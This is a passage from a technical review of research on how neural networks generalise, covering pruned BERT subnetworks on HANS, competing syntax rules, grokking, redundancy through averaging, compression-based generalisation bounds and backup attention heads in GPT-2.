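Bhaskar and colleagues started with a different hypothesis, the "competing subnetworks" explanation others had proposed for grokking. Applied to BERT, it predicts that the subnetworks share few parts and that effective size falls as the network generalises.

The nine shared heads count against the first prediction, and so does the rise in BERT's effective size on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues measured effective size by pruning the network at successive points in fine-tuning, at every multiple of 5% sparsity. BERT's effective size also rose on an equal mixture of MNLI and HANS, as did RoBERTa's on HANS and GPT-2's on the "if" sentences.

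Part of this rise follows from how effective size is measured. Before BERT generalises, it gets almost every difficult HANS sentence wrong. Any small subnetwork that compares words does too, so it matches BERT's accuracy and the effective size is small. Once BERT answers correctly, a subnetwork must also be able to generalise to match it. The comparison between datasets is more telling, because at the end of training a subnetwork large enough to match BERT on MNLI was too small to match it on HANS.

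The measure also depends on the search method. The masks came from a search on the ordinary training task, and HANS seems to have been used only to score the subnetworks. The experiment therefore shows that a search guided by familiar inputs does not find a small subnetwork that generalises well, but BERT may still contain one.

### Two grammatical rules in one network

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran the search on both kinds of input. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" Two rules fit every such example in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "doesn't") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move",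 the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

The training data had 50,000 statements to turn into questions and 50,000 sentences to copy. Some of the sentences to copy had a clause attached to the subject, such as "who doesn't sing", but none of the statements to turn into questions did. Ahuja and colleagues measured how often the network chose the right first word for questions where the linear and hierarchical rules give different answers. A network scores 0% on this generalisation test if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule. Following either rule gives a score of 100% on questions like those in training.

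Ahuja and colleagues learned masks for the network's 48 attention heads, using zero ablation. They did this in three ways, which differed only in the data that guided the search:

- With the ordinary training data, the search removed about 80% of the heads. At a point in training when the full network scored 30% on the generalisation test, the subnetwork scored 23%, with no loss on familiar questions.
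- With 100 examples from the generalisation set, the search found a subnetwork that scored 100% on that test.
- With a search that rewarded good performance on the training data and bad performance on the generalisation examples, the subnetwork scored 0% on the test and 100% on familiar questions, exactly as the linear rule would.

The same weights therefore held a subnetwork for each rule. The one for the linear rule first became detectable after about 6,000 training steps, and the one for the hierarchical rule after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

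Ahuja and colleagues checked whether the searches had created these rules instead of finding them. All three search methods failed on networks with random weights. The researchers also trained a network on data with 10,000 added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, and they could not find a linear subnetwork in it, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings. When the added examples fit only the linear rule, the hierarchical subnetwork was missing instead. The subnetworks in a trained network therefore depended on which rules fit its training data.

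The checks show that random weights cannot supply the rule, but a mask might still combine trained heads in a way that the full network never does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study of how to split a model's weights into interpretable parts, found that masks learned in the usual way often gave subnetworks that scored near 100%, much better than the model they came from. The paper treats this as a sign that the subnetworks misdescribe the model, and recommends a search that also varies the discarded parts in the most damaging way it can find. A subnetwork that scores 100% inside a network that scores 30% fits this warning. Ahuja and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the trained heads are sufficient for either rule, but weaker evidence that two separate mechanisms compete when the whole network runs. The same doubt applies to *Analyzing the Inner Workings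 of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which also fits its masks to the generalisation set to look for a subnetwork that handles new combinations of familiar parts.

Networks with 16 or four heads per layer gave the same result as those with eight. The exception was networks with one head per layer. In these, neither search reliably found its subnetwork, although the full networks scored about 70% on average, compared with about 60% for those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps a network with so few heads cannot keep the rules in separate places, so no choice of heads isolates either rule.

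The search on ordinary training data is the most relevant of the three for someone looking for a circuit. The subnetwork it found lost seven percentage points, much less than BERT's subnetworks lost on swapped subjects and objects. The subnetwork that followed the linear rule perfectly appeared only when the search was set up to favour it. But a search on familiar inputs could not rule that subnetwork out, because it answered every familiar question correctly.

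### Grokking, where the general solution is smaller

In experiments on grokking, the network becomes simpler as it generalises, which seems to be the reverse of the BERT result. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity. Each input in this task is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network has to learn from 1,000 examples. When it grokked, its accuracy on new inputs jumped from chance to 100%.

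To measure the network's size, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with the smallest incoming weights, and looked for the fewest remaining neurons that still gave the same answer as the full network on every input in a set. This number fell by orders of magnitude at grokking, and by the end it was six in three runs and eight in two. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three signs its own detector (2³ = 8), and they worked out a version that needs only six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training did not produce it.

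The neurons that ended up in this subnetwork were almost inactive while the network was memorising. Their weights then grew quickly while the other neurons' weights shrank. After grokking, those other neurons on their own agreed less and less with the full network. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense and a sparse subnetwork that share few neurons.

The dense subnetwork may do more than memorise. In a separate experiment on addition, Merrill and colleagues found that the network solved some new problems before grokking. Its accuracy matched the share of problems that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers in a memorised example, since a + b = b + a. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

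Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 112 + 3 = 2. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. Its final method treats each number as an angle around a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of terms of the form

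cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 )

where k is a frequency, the number of times the circle goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 112. The term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two terms separates them. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

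Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the output by frequency. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) clearly worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already about 0.00000024, so this improvement would hardly change an answer, but it means the discarded part contributed nothing useful to this task.

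They turned these two removals into measurements that they could repeat throughout training. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, and it shows how well the general rule works by itself. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing, and it shows how well the network could do by memory. Together they divide training into three phases:

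1. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell along with training loss. The network was memorising and did not yet use the key frequencies.
2. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was building the general rule and relying on it more for the training examples, but its answers to new problems were still poor.
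3. From about 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the total size of the weights dropped sharply and test loss fell. The network was losing its memorised solution.

The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the general rule had formed, when training removed what was interfering with it. During the second phase, a researcher who kept only the key frequencies would have seen signs of the rule before it showed in the full network's answers, but they would have needed to know which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages.

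The rule is sparse in that it uses only five frequencies, but it uses most of the neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a formula in one of those frequencies. Counting neurons would therefore give a much larger circuit than counting frequencies.

### Why training can favour the general rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by the cost of each solution. Their networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The quantity that training reduces is

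error on the training examples + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, a measure of their total size, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its error by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Training therefore favours whichever solution gets the most confidence from a given norm. Varma and colleagues call such a solution more "efficient".

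A memorised solution has to grow with nearly every new example, while a general rule stays the same size because it already covers them. The memorised solution is therefore smaller when there are few examples, but larger than the general rule above some critical number. Grokking occurs above this number if the network also learns the general rule more slowly, so that it memorises first and the rule then replaces the memorised solution.

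Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can fit. The norm these networks needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples, but it did not rise for networks that used the general rule.

The theory also predicted that a network that has already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples. Nobody had reported this before Varma and colleagues observed it and called it "ungrokking". When they reduced the dataset below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also looked for networks in which the memorising and generalising solutions were about equally efficient. At least six of 200 training runs ended with middling accuracy on new problems, including one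 at 83%.

The ungrokked networks lost their ability to generalise although nobody had deleted a component or shown them a new example. So if a network generalises worse after an engineer prunes it and retrains it on a small sample, the retraining may have caused part of the decline.

Efficiency here refers to the size of the weights, not the number of components. An efficient solution could spread small weights over many neurons, as the one for modular addition seems to. The theory also doesn't imply that the more efficient solution is always better, since below the critical number of training examples the memorised solution is the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues note as a further limit that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and they suspect that another pressure has a similar effect. They also doubt that realistic tasks divide neatly into a memorised solution and a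 general one with nothing between them, as their explanation assumes. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

### Why effective size falls in one case and rises in the other

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different kinds of new input. In the grokking experiments, new inputs are held-out examples from the same source as the training data, such as the 70% of number pairs left out of training. BERT's half-size subnetworks also did well on such examples, but they failed on HANS, where a pattern that held in most of the training data is reversed. The grokking studies did not include a test of that kind, and modular addition hardly allows one, because the 12,769 pairs are the only possible inputs.

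The networks also start from different bad solutions. A network that memorises examples needs more capacity for each one, so replacing the memorised answers with a rule makes its solution smaller. BERT starts by comparing words, which takes only a few heads and works for most of MNLI. It has to add something to handle the exceptions, so its solution gets larger. Whether the effective size rises or falls seems to depend less on generalisation than on the size of the earlier solution.

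The two networks also differ in what happens to the earlier solution. In sparse parity, the neurons that compute the rule are largely separate from the ones that memorised, so the network can lose the memorising neurons without harm. In BERT, the later heads work on the output of the earlier ones, so the network still needs the earlier heads as the first stage of its current solution.

Ahuja and colleagues' networks fit neither description completely. They began with a compact rule, as BERT did, and seem to have kept it alongside a different one. Training time may be part of the reason. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes through its data with strong weight decay, which allowed ample time to shrink any weights that the final rule did not need. Ahuja and colleagues trained theirs for 24 passes, and BERT was trained on MNLI for five. Nobody has shown that BERT would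 lose its unused parts if it were trained for much longer, but there is little reason to expect a tidy minimal circuit in a network that has had little time to lose them.

The studies also measured subnetwork size differently. Merrill and colleagues required the subnetwork to give the same answer as the full network on every input, while Bhaskar and colleagues required only similar accuracy. If a network is guessing, another guesser can match its accuracy but is unlikely to give all the same answers. Before a network generalises, its subnetwork therefore tends to look large by the first measure and small by the second. Neither study applied both measures to the same network, which would be useful.

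These findings are compatible, but the effect of reducing a network depends on how it learned, which can't be determined from its accuracy on familiar inputs. If the network has finished grokking, the discarded parts are leftovers, and a circuit found on familiar inputs is likely to work on new ones from the same source. If the network learned a shortcut and then corrections to it, the corrections are among the first parts to be removed.

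### Tests in larger models

The main results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that are tiny by current standards. Apart from its close relatives, BERT was the largest network in the pruning experiments, and Ahuja and colleagues' transformers had about 18 million parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues studied only classification, and they urge caution about applying their results to models with seven billion parameters or more, which may learn to generalise differently. No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the BERT experiment at that scale, which would compare many subnetworks from one model that score equally on familiar inputs by testing them on shifted ones.

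One recent study that comes close, *Failure by Interference* (2025), examined how language models with up to about seven billion parameters close nested brackets in program code, a task on which they still make mistakes. It attributes the mistakes to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model, which resembles the mixture of rules that Ahuja and colleagues found. It also measured how far individual attention heads generalised across four versions of the task, with one to four closing brackets. In GPT-2 small, 11 heads worked for only one version and one head worked for two. In CodeLlama, one head worked for all four. A circuit drawn from one version could easily leave out the heads that matter for another, though in CodeLlama it might include the head that works for all four.

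Shared cores also appear in larger models. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, and found 17 components common to all six. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. This shared core looks more like general machinery than a shortcut. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared text-copying circuits extracted using inputs from five frequency bands. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, all 25 heads that showed the standard copying pattern appeared in every band's circuit. Those heads did the task properly, whereas BERT's surviving heads relied on a shortcut when isolated. A component's presence in every circuit therefore doesn't show whether it generalises without the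 rest.

The nearest result for deployed models comes from pruning for efficiency. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found that pruned language models can do well on multiple-choice questions and retrieval but often fail when they have to write text. They traced the difference to the last step of the computation, which converts the model's raw scores for the next word into probabilities. Pruning changed the internal representations and the scores only slightly, but the conversion magnified the changes. When the model writes, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the errors build up. A multiple-choice test compares a few options once, so it doesn't expose this build-up. The result does not test Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation, because the model fails when its task changes, not when a shortcut stops working.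 It does extend their practical warning to current language models, because a pruned model can pass the test its makers chose and still fail at something the original did well.

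## Redundancy in wide networks as averaging

In BERT, the heads outside the core corrected a shortcut, which the core heads could not do alone. A component can also help by repeating what others do. If several neurons measure the same property of an input, each with its own small error, their average is more accurate than any one of them. A search for a minimal circuit may keep a few of these neurons and discard the rest as duplicates. Evidence for this redundancy comes from research into why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise.

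### Double descent

Traditional statistics predicts that a model can be too big. With too few parameters it misses the pattern in the data, and with too many it also fits the noise in its training examples. As the model grows, its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise. In neural networks, the error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" in 2019, though others had noticed it earlier. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) recounts that Nakkiran and colleagues then found it across many tasks and architectures. They saw it both when they enlarged a network and when they trained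 one for longer.

Linear models have the same peak, and its cause is easier to see in them. When a model has as many parameters as examples, usually only one setting of the parameters fits every example, so training that fits the examples must end at that setting even if its weights are extreme. With more parameters, many settings fit, and training can end at one with small weights and smooth behaviour between the examples.

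Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a "soft inductive bias". He illustrates it with a 15th-order polynomial and a penalty that is heavier for higher-order terms. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, because the higher-order terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. It can still use those terms when the data are more complicated. On three test problems, this model matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

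In that example, the spare capacity matters during fitting. Once the model has fit a straight line, deleting the other terms doesn't make it worse. But if a network's spare neurons average out noise, they are still useful after training, so deleting them makes the network worse.

Researchers disagree about how much remains to be explained. Wilson argues that decades-old theory explains double descent and "benign overfitting", in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) argues that no existing approach fully explains why the error on new data keeps falling after the training error has reached zero. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that the double descent peak matters much in practice, because it is no longer expected with suitable regularisation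 (measures that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay) and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

Extra width helps even when the peak isn't visible. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. Ten or fewer neurons were enough to fit the training data, so the first descent never appeared, but the error on new digits fell steadily as the layer grew.

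### Random subsets of the last layer

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) looked for an explanation in the last hidden layer, whose activations the network combines into a score for each class. They trained image classifiers, kept a random subset of the neurons in that layer, and set the rest to zero. They then measured the error without retraining the remaining weights, using 500 random subsets of each size.

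The last layer had 512 neurons in two of the networks, one that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and one that judged whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It had 1,024 neurons in the network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Subsets above a critical size (about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100) still classified almost all the training images correctly. A linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from their activations. The small reconstruction errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, like independent noise. Below the critical size, the errors were larger and correlated, because the subset lacked some of the features that the full layer represented. Doimo and colleagues call a subset above the critical size a "clone" of the layer. By this count, the CIFAR-10 layer contains about five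 clones.

The subsets did lose accuracy on new images. Doimo and colleagues compared them with an ensemble, the averaged predictions of 20 separately trained networks, and treated the ensemble's error as the limit that a single network approaches as it gets wider. Above the critical size, a subset's excess error (its error minus this limit) was proportional to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept. Whole networks of different widths followed roughly the same law. For example, a random subset of 200 neurons did about as well as a network trained with 200 neurons in that layer. Below the critical size, the excess error fell faster with each added neuron, because the neurons were still adding new information.

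### Where the square root comes from

Suppose that n neurons all estimate the same quantity s, and that neuron i reports s + eᵢ. The errors eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of the n reports is

s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

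nσ²/n² = σ²/n

The typical error of the average is the square root of this, σ/√n. Four times as many neurons halve it.

If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, which never falls below ρσ² however many neurons there are. The reconstruction errors were uncorrelated, so for them this lower limit is zero.

The network's output layer does the averaging when it adds up weighted activations, so the shared signal accumulates while the independent errors partly cancel. Removing neurons makes all the class scores smaller, but the network's answer depends only on which score is highest.

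How noise in the scores affects the number of wrong answers is less certain. Noise changes the answer mainly on borderline images, where it introduces some errors and corrects others. If the ensemble gets most of these images right, noise introduces more errors than it corrects, and the excess error falls as 1/√n. If the ensemble gets half of them right, the two effects cancel to a first approximation, and the remaining excess error depends on the variance and falls as 1/n. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found the 1/n law in networks trained without weight decay, and Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay might explain the difference. Averaging is therefore a plausible explanation of the 1/√n law that Doimo and colleagues measured, but it can also produce a 1/n law.

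### Cutting 512 neurons to 100

In the CIFAR-10 network, keeping 100 of the 512 neurons multiplies the excess error by √(512/100), or about 2.3, while accuracy on the training images stays near 100%. Someone looking for the smallest subset that fits the training data would stop at about this point and conclude that four fifths of the layer was unnecessary. The critical size is only approximate, since an appendix to the paper puts it at 64 neurons for this network, which would multiply the excess error by 2.8.

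The loss is modest in absolute terms. Whole networks with 128 neurons in the last layer made errors on 4.8% of new images, compared with 3.9% for those with 512. If the square-root law holds exactly between these widths, the error rate has a limit of 3.0%, because the excess over that limit then halves from 1.8 to 0.9 points as the width quadruples. On this estimate, cutting the layer from 512 to 100 neurons raises the error rate from 3.9% to about 5%.

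A search that removes neurons one at a time could easily miss this. Removing the first neuron multiplies the excess error by √(512/511), which adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Even a search that used new images would barely detect the change, so it would probably remove that neuron, then the next, and so on. ACDC's per-connection threshold has the same weakness.

Unlike BERT's loss on HANS, this loss appears on ordinary new images, so researchers could detect it by comparing the final subset with the full network on held-out data. A search might find a better set of 100 neurons than a random one, but Doimo and colleagues did not test this.

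If the 100 neurons are used only to explain the network, the deployed network keeps all 512 and loses no accuracy. The explanation would correctly identify which features the layer represents, since the subset can reconstruct the rest. But it would leave out part of why the network's answers are reliable, because it would treat neurons that reduce noise as surplus.

### When clones form

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks that were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. When they trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the excess error of its subsets did not follow the square-root law, and the subsets' reconstruction errors stayed correlated. The handwritten-digit experiment and Geiger and colleagues' results suggest that extra width can still help such networks, so clones cannot fully explain why wide networks succeed.

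The clones also took time to form. The CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons did too, and the full network's error on new images fell slightly. The late improvement was larger on CIFAR-100, where the error on new images fell from 19.4% to 17.65% between passes 150 and 185, although the training error was already below 0.1%. The clones may not account for all of the late improvement, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was falling towards zero over the same period.

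The result was different on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the standard number, the network misclassified about 8% of its training images. It had no clones, and half of the layer could not reconstruct the rest. Removing neurons also raised the error more steeply than the square-root law predicts. Discarding neurons from this network loses information as well as reducing the averaging.

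Widening only the last layer is not enough. When Doimo and colleagues did this in a narrow CIFAR-10 network, its error on new images barely changed. In another experiment, they kept the last layer at 128 neurons and widened the others, and clones appeared with as few as 16 neurons.

These conditions make clones of this kind unlikely in large language models, though Doimo and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The next word in a text is partly unpredictable, and developers often train on each text only once, so the training error stays well above zero. (Transformers do have backup attention heads, a different kind of redundancy.)

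Averaging across separate language models helps. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train language models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. Under the usual recipes, adding parameters eventually caused overfitting, and the best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. Ensembles of independently trained models reached a lower limit on the loss than single models with this weight decay. With 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the best combination of methods needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline. The result suggests that separately trained models make partly independent errors, but it does not show that the neurons inside one model do.

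### The argument from compression

A different line of work argues that a large network generalises because much of it is dispensable, which makes it equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to a much smaller network. A small network cannot store the answers to a million examples, so if it gets them right, it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new ones.

Older theory used the capacity of a whole class of networks to bound the error on new data. Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that this approach fails for modern networks. Those in his thesis have more than 10 million parameters and train on as few as 50,000 images. Such networks can even fit random labels, in which case they do no better than guessing on new data. Capacity alone therefore can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't.

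The Occam bound looks at the particular model that training produced. If someone can describe the model in b bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ R̂ + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

where R̂ is its error rate on m independent training examples and R is its error rate on new examples from the same source.

The proof starts with a single model fixed in advance, for which the chance that R exceeds R̂ by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). There are at most 2ᵇ models with b-bit descriptions, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2ᵇe^(−2mt²). Setting this last bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square-root term.

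For a model of 100,000 bits, a million examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the term is

√( (69,315 + 3) / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 0.19

If the model makes no mistakes on its training examples, it makes mistakes on at most about 19% of new ones. A network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each takes 160 million bits to write out in full, and for that length the same formula gives an error bound of 7.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful bound requires a much shorter description of the network.

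In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of one layer in an image classifier. The noise was 10% of the input's size, and its effect faded rapidly in later layers. Replacing a layer with a rougher version that has fewer parameters introduces a similar kind of error, which should also fade. They used this stability to prove that they could compress the network, and their generalisation bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones.

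Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first generalisation bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. They trained models from scratch in a heavily compressed form, using the same architecture as GPT-2 small, rather than compressing a finished model. The table gives the average loss in bits per token, where lower is better.

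| | Guaranteed loss (upper limit) | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary model | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – |

Only the compressed model has a useful guarantee, but the ordinary model predicts text much better. A loss of 4.35 bits means giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 10.53 bits means about 1 in 1,500. The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text.

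Later bounds cover better models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This made the number of data points, m, far larger, so the models could be compressed much less. For LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to two bits each, the bounds guaranteed a loss of at most 6.39 bits per token with 70 billion parameters and 4.28 with 7 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. These guarantees cover new continuations of passages in the sampled text, but not new passages.

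Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound on the generalisation gap that tightens as language models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion. In their typical example, the bound still allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, almost as large as the training loss of about 2 nats. The bound applies to a rounded and slightly modified version of the model.

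### What a compression bound leaves open

A bound of this kind covers the compressed network. Arora and colleagues point out that it applies to the original only if the two networks have similar losses on every input, including those outside the training set. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, call this a major drawback and extend the bounds to the original network. In the simplest version of their method, compression is partly random, and for any given input the compressed network's output must be close to the original's with high probability. A circuit that matches the network only on a discovery set does not meet this condition.

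A bound for the compressed network also does not establish that the discarded part was useless. A version of the CIFAR-10 layer with 100 neurons takes fewer bits to describe than one with 512 and makes almost no mistakes on the training images, so its bound can be lower. It still makes more mistakes on new images. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and it is too loose to show the benefit of averaging. The worked example allows a gap of 19 percentage points, while discarding the 412 neurons adds an estimated one point of error. The bound also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover shifted inputs such as HANS.

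Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on what compression removes. They trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas, and others on random sequences that the models could only memorise. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones. This supports the view that compression removes memorised material before general patterns. But they measured accuracy on the training sequences, so the experiment did not test whether the compressed models continued new sequences as well as the original models did. A language model also needs memorised material to recall facts that no general rule would supply.

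## Backup components and several circuits for one behaviour

In the averaging account of redundancy, every neuron improves the network's answers slightly. Two components can also be redundant in a simpler way, when either one is enough to produce a behaviour.

### Components in parallel and in series

Suppose that components A and B work in parallel. Each adds 1 to a score when it detects a cue in the prompt, and the network answers correctly if the score is at least 1. With both in place the score is 2, so removing either one leaves a score of 1 and the answer is still right. The network gets the answer wrong only when both are removed and the score falls to 0.

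Now suppose that A detects the cue and passes the result to B, and that only B affects the score directly. These components work in series, so removing either one stops the cue from affecting the score.

| Removed | A and B in parallel | A and B in series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| A | Right | Wrong |
| B | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that both components are essential in the series network and that neither matters in the parallel one. The conclusion about the parallel network is wrong, but the researcher would discover this only by ablating both components together.

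A program that discards components one by one would test A in the parallel network and discard it because the answer doesn't change. It would then test B and keep it. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. Both circuits are faithful and as small as possible, but they share no components.

The discarded component helps on new inputs only if it works on some that the retained component gets wrong. Suppose neither component fails on the discovery set, but each misses the cue on 10% of new inputs. If the misses are independent, both components fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of new inputs, so the full network is wrong on 1% and the one-component circuit on 10%. If both components miss the cue on the same inputs, the network and the circuit are each wrong on 10%, and the spare component adds nothing. Ablations on the discovery set give the same results in both cases.

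### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, because the right answer ("Mary") is the indirect object of the verb. Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven groups:

- Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated.
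- Two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect the same repetition by another route. The previous-token heads record, at the word after the first "John", which name came before it. The induction heads find that record when "John" appears again.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
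- Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name that the name movers are copying.
- Eight backup name-mover heads contribute little while the name movers are working, but copy the name when those heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they ablated all three name movers together. The margin between the right name and the wrong one fell by only 5%, although the name movers normally do most of the copying.

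### Self-repair is partial and has several causes

Later studies call this kind of compensation self-repair. Researchers measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. The direct effect, d, is the amount the head's own output adds to the score of the right word. If ablating the head lowers that score by Δ, the rest of the network has made up the difference, d − Δ. For example, if d is 2 and the score falls by 0.5, the network has made up for 75% of the lost direct effect.

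*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested the ablation of individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of sentences written for one task. Self-repair was common, but it usually restored only part of the head's direct effect. The amount varied widely between prompts, and on some the score was higher after the ablation than before.

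Some of this repair happens without any other component changing its behaviour. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides its last internal vector by a measure of the vector's size. If removing a head makes the vector 5% smaller, this step enlarges every other component's contribution by about 5%. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling can repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

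Heads that suppress a copied word have a similar effect. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score of "Mary" and a negative head, responding to their output, subtracts 1. Ablating the name movers removes the 3, but it also removes the input that triggers the negative head's −1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task to this mechanism.

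### Do backups help on new inputs?

If backup heads handle inputs that the primary heads get wrong, a circuit without them will fail on those inputs. If they compensate only when someone ablates the primary heads, leaving them out doesn't change the circuit's answers in normal use, but anyone using the circuit to predict the effect of that ablation will get it wrong.

Rescaling and suppression are evidence that repair is largely a side effect. So is the fact that GPT-2's backup heads contribute little when the primary heads are intact, though Wang and colleagues measured this only on sentences that the primary heads handle well.

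McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. No components were missing while these models trained, so training is unlikely to have produced backup heads to compensate for missing ones. The backup heads may have formed because they are useful on other inputs.

There is some evidence of parallel routes in normal operation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that when the language model Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at once. Each draws on a different part of the text: the question, the worked examples or the model's own reasoning so far. If only one of those parts contained the answer, presumably only the pathway that reads it would be useful.

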